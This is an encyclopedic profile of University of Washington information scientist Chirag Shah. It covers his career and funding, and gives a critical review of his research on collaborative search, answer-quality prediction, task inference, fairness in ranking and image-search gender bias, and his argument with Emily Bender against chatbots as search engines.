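# Chirag Shah: career, research and views on AI

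## Education, academic posts and industry work

Chirag Shah is an information scientist and a professor at the University of Washington in Seattle. He studies how people look for information and how search engines, recommender systems and AI agents should serve them. Researchers in his field know him mainly for work on people who search together and on the larger tasks that lead people to search. He reached a wider audience with findings on gender bias in image search, and when he and the linguist Emily Bender argued against using language models as search engines. His latest books, *Agent Nation* and *Raising AI*, are for general readers. He calls himself an "AI pragmatist" in an article from his own department, UW iSchool's *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026). By this he means someone who neither gives in to the hype nor wants to stop everything out of fear.

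Information retrieval is the study and building of systems that find and rank documents or other items in answer to a query. Information seeking is what people do to meet a need for information, and typing queries is only one part of it. For example, when someone planning a week in Lisbon types "hotels Alfama" into a search engine, putting the hotels in a useful order is a retrieval problem. That person's information seeking also includes asking a friend who has been there, reading half a guidebook, and starting again after changing the dates.

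A recommender system picks out songs, films or hotels that a user will probably like, without needing a query. It relies mostly on the past behaviour of that user and of others with similar tastes. Developers train a large language model on very large amounts of text so that it can generate text. Chatbots and AI search run on such models. An AI agent returns information and also takes actions on someone's behalf, so it would find a hotel in Lisbon and book it.

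Shah works in an "iSchool", short for information school. Many American universities formed their iSchools from older library schools. Washington's still trains librarians, along with museum staff and students of informatics and information management. UW iSchool's *Research with Impact* lists information access, equity and ethics among the school's research aims. The setting matters for Shah's interests because people who build search systems there work alongside people who study the users.

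### Degrees and internships

Shah earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the Dharamsinh Desai Institute of Technology in Nadiad, Gujarat, India, in 2000. He then took two master's degrees, one in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2002 and one in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2006. He was already moving towards search by 2004, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) paid for him to travel to Sheffield for SIGIR, its conference on information retrieval.

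For his doctorate, Shah moved from computer science departments to the School of Information and Library Science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Gary Marchionini, who studies how people interact with search systems, supervised his dissertation, "A framework to support user-centric collaborative information seeking", which Shah completed in March 2010. In collaborative information seeking, two or more people knowingly search together towards a shared goal.

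As a student, Shah spent summers working at three industrial and government laboratories, according to his 2019 curriculum vitae, Rutgers University's *Chirag Shah*. In 2004 he was at the Honda Research Institute in Mountain View, California, where he worked on automated plan building for ASIMO, the company's walking humanoid robot, so that it could determine the steps needed to do a job. In 2006 he worked at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo on story link detection, which means deciding whether two news stories concern the same event. In 2007 he worked at the Fuji Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto on video search and on retrieval for people searching together. He shared the best-paper award at SIGIR the following year.

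### Rutgers and Washington

In July 2010 Shah became an assistant professor in the Department of Library and Information Science at Rutgers University in New Brunswick, New Jersey. From 2013 he was also an affiliate member of the graduate faculty in computer science. Rutgers promoted him to associate professor with tenure, effective 1 July 2016. A year later the university named him a Chancellor's Scholar, an award worth $5,000 a year for five years.

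He moved to the University of Washington in 2019, again as associate professor, and became a full professor sometime between 2021 and mid-2024. *iNews 2021* (2021), the UW iSchool's magazine, lists him as an associate professor in a notice of his election as chair of a new AI interest group in the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T), the field's professional body. ASIS&T called him professor when it announced a prize for him in June 2024. He also holds adjunct professorships in two other Washington departments, the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering and Human Centered Design & Engineering.

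### The InfoSeeking Lab and RAISE

Shah founded the InfoSeeking Lab in the month he arrived at Rutgers and took it with him to Seattle. Its early work was largely about how people search, alone and in groups, and about question-and-answer sites. The lab also builds search and recommendation tools.

As of early 2019, Shah listed $3,988,865 in outside grants, more than 90% of it from seven grants.

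| Funder | Years | Amount | Project | Shah's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 2017–2019 | $1,426,420 | Interactive media-literacy technology for drug prevention in community groups | Co-investigator |
| National Science Foundation | 2017–2020 | $499,656 | "Information fostering", or being proactive in information seeking | Principal investigator |
| National Science Foundation | 2014–2017 | $499,425 | Describing and evaluating whole search sessions | Co-principal investigator |
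| Institute of Museum and Library Services | 2016–2019 | $490,973 | Online question answering in science and technology education | Principal investigator |
| Institute of Museum and Library Services | 2012–2015 | $272,996 | Collaborative information seeking in libraries | Principal investigator |
| Institute of Museum and Library Services | 2011–2013 | $250,000 | Bringing library reference services and question-and-answer sites together | Co-principal investigator |
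| National Science Foundation | 2012–2015 | $219,126 | SOCRATES, a system for social media research | Principal investigator |

More than a third of the total is the drug-prevention grant, which other researchers led and which has little to do with search. The grants that Shah led come to about $1.75 million. Almost all the money was public, and federal agencies paid for most of his research at Rutgers. Google, Amazon, Yahoo and the homework site Brainly together supplied about $280,000, or 7% of the total, part of it as credit for cloud computing.

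At Washington, Shah co-founded a second group, the Center for Responsibility in AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE), which he still co-directs. The lab and the centre match the two lines of research he describes in *Chirag Shah*, a short biography in Information Matters. One is making search and recommendation smart and proactive, and the other is finding out how such systems can be fair, transparent and ethical. His colleague Tanushree Mitra, who studies the effects of generative AI on different societies, is also part of RAISE.

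### Work for companies and the United Nations

Shah has held various industry roles alongside his academic work for most of his career. He first joined the staff of Texifter, a startup in Springfield, Massachusetts, as director of web technologies in September 2009, while finishing his doctorate. The company developed tools for extracting and analysing information from online sources. He left the post after a year but stayed on as scientific adviser until 2012. He was also building his own research software during this period. His program ContextMiner won the American Political Science Association's 2010 software award, and a $12,616 grant that began at the Smithsonian Institution paid for further development.

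His link with Brainly, where school students answer one another's homework questions, began in September 2015 with $30,000 in unrestricted research funding. The company also gave him access to its data, and from June 2016 to August 2017 he was also its paid consultant. For one summer, Brainly was his funder, data source and client at the same time, which is relevant to his papers from those years on educational question answering.

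Shah began consulting for the United Nations' data analytics group in September 2016 and was still doing so in 2019. According to a biography at LLRX, a web journal on law and technology, the projects concerned social and political issues, peacekeeping, climate change and energy. From May 2018 to January 2019 he was also a visiting research scientist at Spotify. Music services are well suited to studying recommendation because listeners often have no particular song to search for.

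Shah has worked at Amazon, and the company has also funded his university research through two Amazon Research Awards. Amazon Science's *Chirag Shah* dates these to 2018 and 2022. The first, worth $100,000 and running from February 2019, paid for work on the "cold start" problem, the difficulty of making recommendations when a user or an item is new and there is no past behaviour to learn from. The second project, "Fairness as a service", treated fairness as one of several goals that a search or recommendation system has to optimise at once.

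An Amazon Scholar is an academic who works on the company's technical problems, usually part-time, while keeping a university post. Shah was a Scholar while he was an associate professor at the University of Washington, and worked on personalisation and recommendation. His UW iSchool profile lists Amazon under consulting for 2019 and 2026, without job titles. The LLRX biography published with his 2021 article describes him as a current Scholar. The appointment therefore most likely began in 2019 and lasted until at least about 2021. It is unclear whether the 2026 work is also as a Scholar.

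The other engagements on the list were shorter: Microsoft's research arm in Redmond, where his frequent co-author Ryen White works, in 2020; the picture agency Getty Images in Seattle in 2021; and the consulting firm Keystone Strategy in 2024. WorldatWork's *Chirag Shah*, a speaker biography from 2026, also lists TikTok and says he typically joins industry labs as a visiting researcher.

Shah is the founder and chief executive of VersarAI, which the University of Washington described in July 2026 as a startup that turns his research on AI agents into applications for businesses. He therefore has a commercial stake in the adoption of agents while also writing about what can go wrong with them. That stake is relevant when weighing his advice that organisations should adopt agents carefully rather than avoid them altogether. It doesn't make his warnings less sincere, since they go against his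 commercial interest, if anything.

### Books, editing and honours

Shah's textbook *A Hands-On Introduction to Data Science* was published by Cambridge University Press in 2020. *A Hands-On Introduction to Machine Learning* followed in 2023. In 2026 he revised the data science textbook as two books, one for the programming language Python and one for R. He has also co-written papers on how information schools should teach data science. The title of one, from 2021, calls for an approach that is "human-centered, socially responsible, and context-driven".

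His books for other researchers follow his work on search: *Collaborative Information Seeking* (2012), *Social Information Seeking* (2017), and *Task Intelligence for Search and Recommendation* (2021, with White). His university profile credits him with seven books and his WorldatWork biography with eight. It is unclear how either counts edited collections or revised editions. Both credit him with nearly 200 peer-reviewed articles.

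He is also the founding editor-in-chief of *Information Matters*, an online magazine about information science.

Of Shah's honours, the Karen Spärck Jones Award is the most closely tied to information retrieval. The British Computer Society's information retrieval group gives the award in memory of the British computer scientist who showed in 1972 that a search system should give more weight to words that occur in few documents, an idea that search engines still use. Shah's university profile gives the year of his award as 2019 in the text and 2020 in a list further down the page.

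ASIS&T made Shah a Distinguished Member in 2021, and ACM did the same in 2022. In 2023 the ASIS&T group for research on information behaviour honoured his contributions to that subject. In 2024 he received ASIS&T's Research in Information Science Award, which recognises a systematic "program of research" in a single area rather than one study or a lifetime's work. The two ASIS&T prizes come from a community concerned with people's behaviour, and the Spärck Jones award comes from one concerned with the performance of systems. These communities do not always read each other's work, and Shah's standing in both is unusual.

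### Positions in late 2026

As of November 2026, Shah was a professor at the University of Washington iSchool, directed the InfoSeeking Lab, co-directed RAISE and ran VersarAI. Earlier that year he brought CHIIR, ACM's conference on how people interact with information and retrieval systems, to his campus, according to an April item in UW iSchool's *Research Updates* (2026).

In July the university announced that he would hold the Fulbright Distinguished Chair in Entrepreneurship and Innovation at RMIT University in Melbourne, where he plans to study how startups can use AI agents responsibly. Fulbright is the United States government's academic exchange programme. According to Fulbright Australia's *U.S. Fulbright Distinguished Chair in Entrepreneurship and Innovation*, the chair is for full professors or people of equivalent rank and lasts five to six months. The award belongs to the 2026–2027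 round, and the university's announcement gave no starting date.

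## Research on how people search

A web search engine normally serves one person typing one query at a time. Much of Shah's research concerns the other people who could help with a search and the purpose behind it, both of which this arrangement leaves out. In his doctoral proposal at North Carolina, Shah observed that most retrieval systems were designed for a lone user. He planned to study people who search for the same thing together, and to build and test software for them. *Social Information Seeking* (Shah, 2017) later distinguished between seeking information "with" other people, which is collaboration, and seeking it "through" them, for example by asking strangers a question online.

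### Searching with a partner

Shah's full definition of collaborative information seeking adds that the group is small, its members interact, and all of them benefit. One of his examples is a group of siblings looking for diabetes-friendly recipes for their mother.

Recommender systems also use one person's behaviour to help another, often by a method called collaborative filtering, but the people involved aren't collaborating. Someone who buys a cookbook shares no goal with the stranger who later sees it recommended, and probably doesn't know that the purchase had any effect. The siblings, by contrast, can divide up the work, argue about a recipe and change their plan.

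People who search together may read the same pages if they don't know what their partners are doing, but they lose search time if they keep stopping to report. Researchers call knowing what a partner is doing "awareness", and Shah worked with a scheme that divides it into four kinds. Group awareness is knowing what the others are doing now, and workspace awareness is knowing what they have put in the shared collection. Contextual awareness is knowing the project's goals and what material would be useful for it. Peripheral awareness comes from the record of earlier work, which should be available without getting in the way.

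During his doctorate, Shah built these ideas into Coagmento, a browser add-on with a toolbar and a sidebar. Partners could chat, save pages or highlighted passages to a shared collection, and look through each other's queries and finds. Coagmento let its users decide who did what, whereas the system behind the SIGIR paper that won Shah and his co-authors a prize in 2008 gave the two searchers fixed roles and used each one's work to change what the other saw.

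In *Awareness in collaborative information seeking* (2010), Shah and Marchionini tested three versions of the system with 42 pairs over two sessions each. A record of one's own actions helped when a search continued into another session, but awareness of the partner mattered more. Showing the partner's activity did not make the system harder to use or noticeably increase mental load. This was useful to designers, who had reason to fear that a constant display would be distracting.

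*Do two heads search better than one?* reports that pairs of students found target information more often and faster than students working alone. This doesn't show that collaboration itself helps, because a pair can be expected to have some advantage from drawing on two people's knowledge. To test whether collaboration adds anything beyond two separate searches, Shah and González-Ibáñez (2011), in *Evaluating the synergic effect of collaboration in information seeking*, compared real pairs with artificial pairs, which they made by pooling the results of two people who had searched alone.

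The experiment had four conditions: one person alone, two people sharing a computer, two people in the same room with a computer each, and two people in different places. In every condition, participants had to collect material for a newspaper report on the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, covering its causes, the response of BP and the government, the damage, the clean-up and the lessons. Each session lasted 30 minutes, including about 20 minutes of searching and judging what they found. A data set from this study that Shah's group analysed the following year covers 11 people who searched alone and 120 who worked in pairs. The 2011 analysis may have used fewer.

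The main measures were how many different pages a team visited, how many of those no other team had found, and how many were useful, meaning that someone stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. Real pairs with a computer each covered more unique and useful information than the artificial pairs. Pairs sharing one computer covered fewer sources, as one would expect when only one person can browse at a time. Partners in different places also tried a wider range of queries than the artificial pairs or the partners in the same room.

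The artificial pairs are a good control for the number of people, but they don't show where the advantage comes from. Two strangers searching alone will both open the most obvious pages, while real partners can agree that one takes the clean-up and the other takes the economic damage. Shah and González-Ibáñez call the gain "synergy", but simple division of labour could produce it. Adding a condition in which people search alone on different assigned subtopics would help separate the two explanations. The oil-spill task was also easy to divide because it came with a list of aspects to cover. The measures describe what people found, not how good a report they could write from it.

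The statistics also need some care, because the 55 artificial pairs all come from eleven solo searchers. Each searcher appears in ten pairs, so one unusually fast or slow person affects ten results, and the 55 pairs provide much less evidence than 55 independent pairs would.

Later experiments at Rutgers support the finding about distance. People in the same room tended to look at the same material, while partners who were apart and had limited contact explored more varied material with less mental strain. Shah, Hendahewa and González-Ibáñez (2015) found in *Two's company, but three's no crowd* that groups of three did better than pairs on many measures of an exploratory search. In *Two's not always company*, the same researchers later studied 12 individuals, ten pairs and 12 groups of three doing a complex fact-finding task.

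Collaborative search software never became popular. Shah acknowledged its low adoption in 2017 and attributed it to the mental effort of using the systems, the time it takes to learn them and their poor connection with the rest of a group's work. Siblings who want to share a recipe can already paste a link into a message, so a special search system has to be enough of an improvement to justify asking everyone in the family to install it.

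### Asking strangers

Community question answering needs much less coordination. One person posts a question, others reply when they like, and the asker or the community picks the best answer. Yahoo! Answers, which closed in 2021, was the largest English-language example for years. Unlike a search engine, which finds existing documents, these sites give the asker replies written for that question. The people who reply are not hired experts, as on a paid service, or the asker's friends, as on Facebook.

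A question-and-answer site depends on having enough people willing to answer. Yahoo! Answers deducted points for asking and awarded them for answering, and Shah and two colleagues found that its most active users answered far more questions than they asked. Google Answers relied on 535 hired answerers. Many questions there received no reply, and Google closed the service in 2006.

Answer quality varies on sites where anyone can reply. In *Evaluating and predicting answer quality in community QA*, Shah and Pomerantz (2010) asked whether a computer could pick out the answer an asker would choose. They selected Yahoo! Answers questions with at least five replies each and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate every reply on 13 criteria, including whether it was complete, polite, easy to read and original. Five workers rated each reply, so each question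 required at least 325 ratings. The ratings agreed well with the askers' choices, but Shah later described this way of judging answers as very expensive.

The researchers then replaced the human ratings with features that software can extract from the question, the reply and the profile of the reply's author, such as the length of the reply and how many points and "best answers" the author had already earned. They trained several classifiers on these features, including logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the reply is the best one. To test the model, they divided the data into ten parts, trained it on nine and predicted the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test.

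The model's accuracy was about 84% or 85%, which is less impressive than it sounds because most replies are not the best one. If every question has at least five replies and one best answer, a program that rejects every reply is right at least 80% of the time. Calefato and colleagues (2019), in *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites*, describe the data as roughly 1,300 questions and 5,000 replies, which would make that 80% about 74%. The model's advantage over such a program was therefore somewhere between 4 and 11 percentage points.

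Calefato and colleagues criticise the study for reporting only accuracy, which is unreliable when one class is much larger than the other. They also note that Shah and Pomerantz did not check whether their features were strongly correlated. Correlated features can still predict well, but they make it difficult to tell how much each one contributes. For example, a Yahoo! user's points, level and number of best answers all rise together. This weakens the paper's comparison of individual features more than its general conclusion that knowing about the author helps.

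The area under the curve, or AUC, is better suited to classes of unequal size. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen best answer above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gives 0.5. Shah reached 0.98 in 2015 with a different model and 23,000 question-and-answer pairs, but Calefato and colleagues attribute much of this to an easier test, in which every question had exactly five answers. Their own best model scored 0.94 on the programming site Stack Overflow but only 0.74 when they applied it to programming questions on Yahoo! Answers, so the signs of a good answer on one site evidently don't transfer fully to another.

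The models are also limited because they learn which answer the asker will prefer. However well they predict this, the preferred answer may be wrong, because someone who needs to ask may not know enough to recognise the correct one. This matters a great deal for a question about drug doses, though it hardly matters for restaurant recommendations.

### The task behind the query

In Shah's work, a task is the larger activity, at work or in daily life, that leads someone to search. The same query can serve very different tasks. "Hotels Alfama" might come from a tourist choosing a room, a hotel owner checking competitors' prices, or a student writing about how tourism has changed the district. The query leaves out the background that people usually include when they write a question for other people, such as "I'm going to Lisbon with a baby, where should we stay?"

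Shah's main partner on this subject has been Ryen White of Microsoft, and their work on it began with collaborative search. In *Pseudo-Collaboration as a Method to Perform Selective Algorithmic Mediation*, González-Ibáñez, Shah and White (2012) proposed that a system could determine when a lone searcher would benefit from a partner. It would find someone with a similar need, then simulate how the search would go with that person's queries and pages added. If the benefit was large enough, it would pass the useful parts on to the searcher.

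They tried this on the oil-spill sessions, combining the 131 participants into all 8,515 possible pairs. Effectiveness was the share of visited pages that were useful, and efficiency was effectiveness divided by the number of queries. Someone who visits 20 pages, finds eight useful and types four queries has an effectiveness of 0.4 and an efficiency of 0.1. In the simulations, a well-chosen partner improved both, although only around 60% of the combinations helped in the later stages of the task.

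Every participant could also have done better with a selected recording than with their real partner. This is consistent with the 2011 result, which compared real pairs with artificial pairs in general. Here the researchers picked the best matches from 130 candidates after the sessions were over, and a search through that many will nearly always find a good one. Minute by minute, the simulated partner was significantly better than the real one only about 2% of the time.

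*Capturing Collabportunities* (González-Ibáñez, Shah and White, 2015) extended the method to the logs of thousands of people using a commercial search engine. "Collabportunities" are chances to work together that people miss because they search alone. In the laboratory everyone had the same task, so the researchers did not have to find people with similar needs. On the open web a system has to infer what each person is trying to do, and much of Shah and White's later work is about that problem.

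In 2018 Shah named systems that help people before they ask "information fostering" systems. Search engines already suggest queries and documents, but these suggestions are of limited use to people who don't know what they don't know. A fostering system would try to recognise the work someone is doing and predict where that work will go wrong. It could then suggest a page to read, a different strategy or a person to consult.

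Shah and White's book *Task Intelligence for Search and Recommendation* (2021) distinguishes what a person is asking for from why they want it and how they are going about it, and reviews ways to detect each. "Taking Search to Task" (2023), which Shah wrote with White and four other co-authors, proposes that researchers represent a task as a tree. Large goals branch into smaller ones, and a system can move up, down or across the branches.

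Suppose somebody searches over four days for flights from Seattle to Lisbon, the weather in Lisbon in March, folding pushchairs, and "hotels Alfama". The place names and timing suggest that most of these queries belong to one task, a trip. The pushchair makes it likely that a small child is going too. Moving up the tree from the hotel query leads to the family holiday, and moving across leads to getting around the city. There the system could find that Alfama is steep and many of its lanes have steps, a problem the searcher has not thought of. It could point this out and suggest hotels in Baixa, the flat district next door.

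But the pushchair may be a present for a friend. People work on several tasks at once, leave them for weeks and share computers with their families, all of which makes tasks hard to infer. A wrong guess is also more annoying in an unrequested suggestion than in a list of results, where people can skip it. Eric Horvitz, White's colleague at Microsoft, set out the trade-off in 1999. If a good suggestion brings a benefit *b*, a bad one does harm *c*, and the system's guess is right with probability *p*, the system should make a suggestion only when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a good suggestion saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes one, a 10% chance of being right is enough. But the harm is usually greater than a lost minute, because people who get nine useless suggestions for every good one will turn the feature off.

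Inferring tasks also reduces privacy, because the system has to keep people's queries and connect them over days or weeks. In 2006 AOL released the search histories of about 650,000 users with their names removed, and *The New York Times* identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. An inferred task can be more revealing than any of the queries behind it. Searches for a small flat, a solicitor and a new school are each unremarkable, but together they suggest a divorce that the searcher's spouse may not know about.

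Letting people state the task themselves, for instance in a to-do list, can reduce both problems. Someone who writes "Lisbon with the baby, March" has told the system enough for it to warn about the steps, and has chosen what to disclose. But this takes extra effort, which is also one reason people avoided collaborative search systems.

### Sorting intents with a language model

People write longer requests to chatbots than to search engines and explain more, which gives researchers more material to study. An intent is what someone wants from a particular exchange. A single task, such as planning a trip to Lisbon, might involve several intents, such as looking up a fact, comparing hotels and drafting an email. To study intents in millions of conversations, researchers need a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories with definitions. Experts can write one by hand, but this is slow, and the categories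 may not suit a new kind of service.

Shah, White and a large group of colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, used a language model for much of this work in "Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies", circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. The model processes a sample of logs and proposes categories, each with a description and examples. People check and revise these, and the model then uses the approved version to label more logs. For Microsoft's Bing Chat, this produced five categories: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure.

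The human check is meant to prevent a circular result. If the same model invents the categories and sorts conversations into them, it can be consistent and still miss what users want. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) describes two people coding and discussing 30 segments of Bing Chat conversations. Thirty segments are enough to expose a confusing definition, but they average only six per category and can't establish a precise rate of agreement. If two coders agreed on 24 of the 30, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. A rare intent might not appear in the sample.

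Other researchers have since tested the categories more widely. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* started from them, applied them to ChatGPT conversations, added others such as use through a programming interface, and used the resulting list in a survey of 411 people. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) drew on the Bing categories and others to create a new taxonomy, and a study with 712 participants supported it. Both papers ended up with different lists, which suggests that the five categories fit a search-oriented chatbot better than chatbots in general.

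*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's 365 Copilot Chat, merged categories of user intent from product managers with categories that a language model had generated from ChatGPT conversations. The model's categories came from TnT-LLM, a method that Shah and White helped develop. A smaller model then classified one randomly chosen prompt from each Copilot conversation, with three other prompts as context. This makes it practical to count intents on a large scale, but it mostly doesn't show the tasks behind them. For example, a request to draft an email to a hotel counts as content generation whether the user is booking a room or complaining about a stay.

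## Biased results and the case against chatbots as search engines

Shah's research on tasks focuses on serving the person who searches. His work on bias also considers the people, businesses and points of view that appear in the results, including those ranked too low for most searchers to see.

### Fairness in ranking

Fairness in ranking is a requirement on how results about different groups share the positions in a ranked list, and therefore the attention. Relevance is how well each result answers the query, and diversity is whether the list includes the different kinds of result at all.

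Suppose a search for "hotels Alfama" returns ten results, with relevance scores falling evenly from 0.90 to 0.81. The first seven are chain hotels and the last three are family guesthouses. All ten are relevant, and the list is diverse because it includes both kinds. But people look mostly at the top. A common model of attention gives place *i* a weight of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so the first place counts 1, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. The guesthouses have 30% of the places but only 20% of the attention. Moving them to second, fifth and eighth place raises their share of attention to 29%, while total relevance, weighted in the same way, falls by only 0.5%. If the guesthouses had scored only 0.40 each, the same move would have reduced total relevance by about 6%.

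In *Toward creating a fairer ranking in search engine results*, Gao and Shah (2020) compared two standards of fairness. Statistical parity gives each group the same number of places near the top. Disparate impact fairness gives each group a share of the top places that matches its share of all the results. If 30 of 100 hotels are guesthouses, statistical parity requires five guesthouses in the top ten, while disparate impact fairness requires three.

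They used software to group Google's top 100 results for each of 100 queries by topic, and found that the highest-ranked results were unbalanced by either standard. They then reordered the results. A version of the "ε-greedy" method, which mostly keeps the existing order but makes a random choice with probability ε, increased fairness and diversity without reducing relevance. No method was best in every situation.

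Seventeen of Google's top 20 results for "coffee health" stressed benefits and three mentioned harms. Parity would require ten of each, which would mislead readers if most of the medical evidence favours coffee. Parity makes more sense as a standard for hotels competing for customers than for claims that may be true or false.

### Image searches for "CEO"

Before Shah moved to the University of Washington, researchers there had shown that image search under-represented women in some jobs. According to the university's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women made up 11% of Google's top 100 images for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. Google later changed its results. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested whether the fix held when the query changed slightly.

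The researchers searched for ten occupations on Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia), with and without the words "United States", and collected up to 200 images each time. Amazon's face-analysis software labelled the gender of the people shown, and paid workers did the labelling where it found too few faces. The researchers then compared the results with American labour statistics.

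Google's results for "CEO" roughly matched the statistics, but its results for "CEO United States" showed far fewer women. Adding "United States" also changed the gender balance on the other three engines, though the pattern varied by occupation. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave different results. Shah told the University of Washington that he wanted a systematic remedy rather than a "whack-a-mole" approach.

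The added words may also have changed what the query meant. "CEO" alone could bring up mostly stock photographs, and "CEO United States" the actual heads of large companies. Women ran about 8% of Fortune 500 companies in 2021, so a page of men could accurately represent that narrower group. The experiment doesn't show whether the results came from this change in meaning or from a superficial fix by Google, although a change in meaning would not explain why spelling out "CEO" made a difference.

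Feng and Shah measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. They calculated it for the first image, the first two, and so on down the list, then averaged the results. A list that showed 11% women throughout, when the true figure was 27%, would score about 0.10.

They tried three ways of reordering the images:

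- **Epsilon-greedy** gives each image the same chance of swapping places with a random one further down.
- **Relevance-aware swapping** makes a swap less likely for images near the top.
- **Fairness-greedy** works down the list, checks which gender is most under-represented so far, and moves up the next image of that gender.

The table gives Google's scores for four of the ten occupations, with both swapping methods at their strongest reported setting.

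| Query, plus "United States" | Original | Epsilon-greedy | Relevance-aware | Fairness-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

The full results are more mixed than the university's announcement, which credited all three methods with reducing bias where it was large. At this setting, epsilon-greedy reduced bias for four of the seven occupations that started above 0.1 and increased it for the other three. Fairness-greedy reduced bias for all ten occupations, but it was almost certain to show an improvement because the researchers scored it against the same labour statistics it uses as its target.

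The study did not test whether the reordered images suited the query less well. The relevance-aware method assumes that the engine's original order is right and gives the first image a weight of nearly 1, the second 0.62 and the tenth 0.27. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) scored relevance in a later test on occupations and found a trade-off between fairness and relevance, with no method best on both.

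That study also described a set of nurse images, about 72% of them showing women, as very highly biased towards women. By Feng and Shah's standard, the same images would show too few women, since nearly nine in ten American nurses are women. Whether search results are fair therefore depends on whether they should reflect the actual workforce or show men and women equally. The 2022 findings also date from the start of the decade, and the results for these queries may have changed since.

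Mitra (2025) objects more broadly that fairness research leaves the values and economic incentives behind information retrieval largely unchallenged. A company could apply fairness-greedy to every query and still decide alone what to index and how to make money from it. Shah's work with Bender does challenge those incentives.

### "Situating Search"

In 2021 Donald Metzler and three colleagues at Google published "Rethinking Search", a proposal for a search system built around a language model. The system would answer questions in prose, as an expert would, and cite supporting documents. Google also presented two systems with similar aims that year, LaMDA and MUM. Shah and Bender replied to all three in *Situating Search*, published in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

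Shah and Bender's technical premise is that language models learn the form of language and not its meaning. A model learns to predict words from other words, and they argue that text alone contains no signal from which it could learn what the words refer to. They therefore call it a category error to expect such a model to do arithmetic or reason about time. When it answers correctly, in their view, it has only happened to combine suitable strings from its training data.

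Later evidence has weakened this premise. Language models now solve research problems in mathematics and produce proofs that other software can check line by line, which lucky recombination does not explain. If the models still understand nothing, then correct answers evidently don't require understanding. The rest of the argument does not depend on this premise, because even an adviser who understands a subject perfectly can leave out alternatives that the other person needed to see.

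Shah and Bender next argue that finding an answer is only one of the things people do when they search. They use a framework by the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, in which a person may be:

- searching for a known item or scanning what is there;
- trying to learn or to select something;
- able to specify what they want or only to recognise it;
- looking for information itself or for a description of what information exists.

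The combinations make 16 strategies. Shah and Bender match 20 common search intentions to five of these strategies, and place only five of the intentions under the one closest to simple lookup. They describe the matching as subjective. It also counts kinds of search rather than how often people do them, and someone may check opening times far more often than they buy a mattress.

One of their examples is a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list of results lets the tenant see this range and learn to tell the organisations apart, while a single answer may blend several of them. Another example is someone looking for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse who doesn't know that it depends on their insurance. Ordinary search results show the names of different insurers, which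 gives the person a chance to notice this.

A good librarian would ask about the insurance. Shah and Bender thought that a dialogue agent could do this only with "science-fiction level advances in technology". Chatbots can now ask such questions, and can list several organisations with a link to each. The nurse example therefore now supports conversational search, provided that the chatbot recognises when it needs to ask.

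The last argument against using chatbots as search engines is that one fluent answer is harder to question than a set of sources. It seems final, and it can confirm a false assumption in the question. In 2021 Google answered a query about the "ugliest language in India" with Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak, when it should have rejected the question. A synthesised answer also hides where each part came from, whereas someone looking at a page of stereotyped images can at least ask who published them and what is missing. Because a single answer has no ten result positions to share out, its fairness has to be judged by which sources went into it and how it describes them.

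Shah and Bender propose changing search, either through a set of tools with clear hand-offs between them or through one system that supports all 16 strategies. They also call for search that is free of the incentive to sell prominent placement.

### What good tools and a healthy web require

Shah and Bender returned to the subject after ChatGPT became popular. Their 2024 paper, *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, reviewed what people want from such systems, including relevance, variety, speed, personalisation, interaction and transparency. They argued that chatbots tend to sacrifice transparency and user control for personalisation and conversation.

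They also defended "friction", a small amount of effort that gives people time to question a result or change their question. This could be unpopular. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* cites a survey of more than 1,300 people in which 61% could not imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. The paper also reports a study of people looking for a suitable clinical trial. Among those who knew little about health information, a third succeeded with a conversational agent and none with an ordinary search engine. The agent dated from 2016 and was nothing like ChatGPT, but the result counts against the idea that conversational search puts less experienced searchers at a disadvantage.

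The paper accepts some uses of language models, such as classifying documents or rephrasing a query, because the searcher still sees the original sources. It sets much stricter conditions for generated text: only the form of the language should matter, its fluency should not mislead people, people must be able to filter out bias, and the developer must have built the model without data theft, exploitative labour or wasteful use of energy and water. Translating a description into computer code comes close to meeting the first condition, and the user can run the code to check it.

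Shah and Bender describe a healthy web as one where people can find out where information came from and learn which sources to trust. AI-generated material can make this harder as it spreads from one site to another. In August 2023 Bender shared a picture of a "baby peacock" on Facebook, and friends told her that it was fake. The next day she searched for real ones and found the same image and others like it prominent in Google's image results. This is a nuisance for a parent checking a child's homework, but the same process can affect medical pictures and advice.

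### Systems that cite their sources

Most AI search tools now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds web pages and a language model then writes an answer based on them, usually with links. This addresses part of the 2022 criticism. Shah and Bender acknowledged in 2024 that showing sources reduces the risk, but said researchers still had to find out when people click through to check them.

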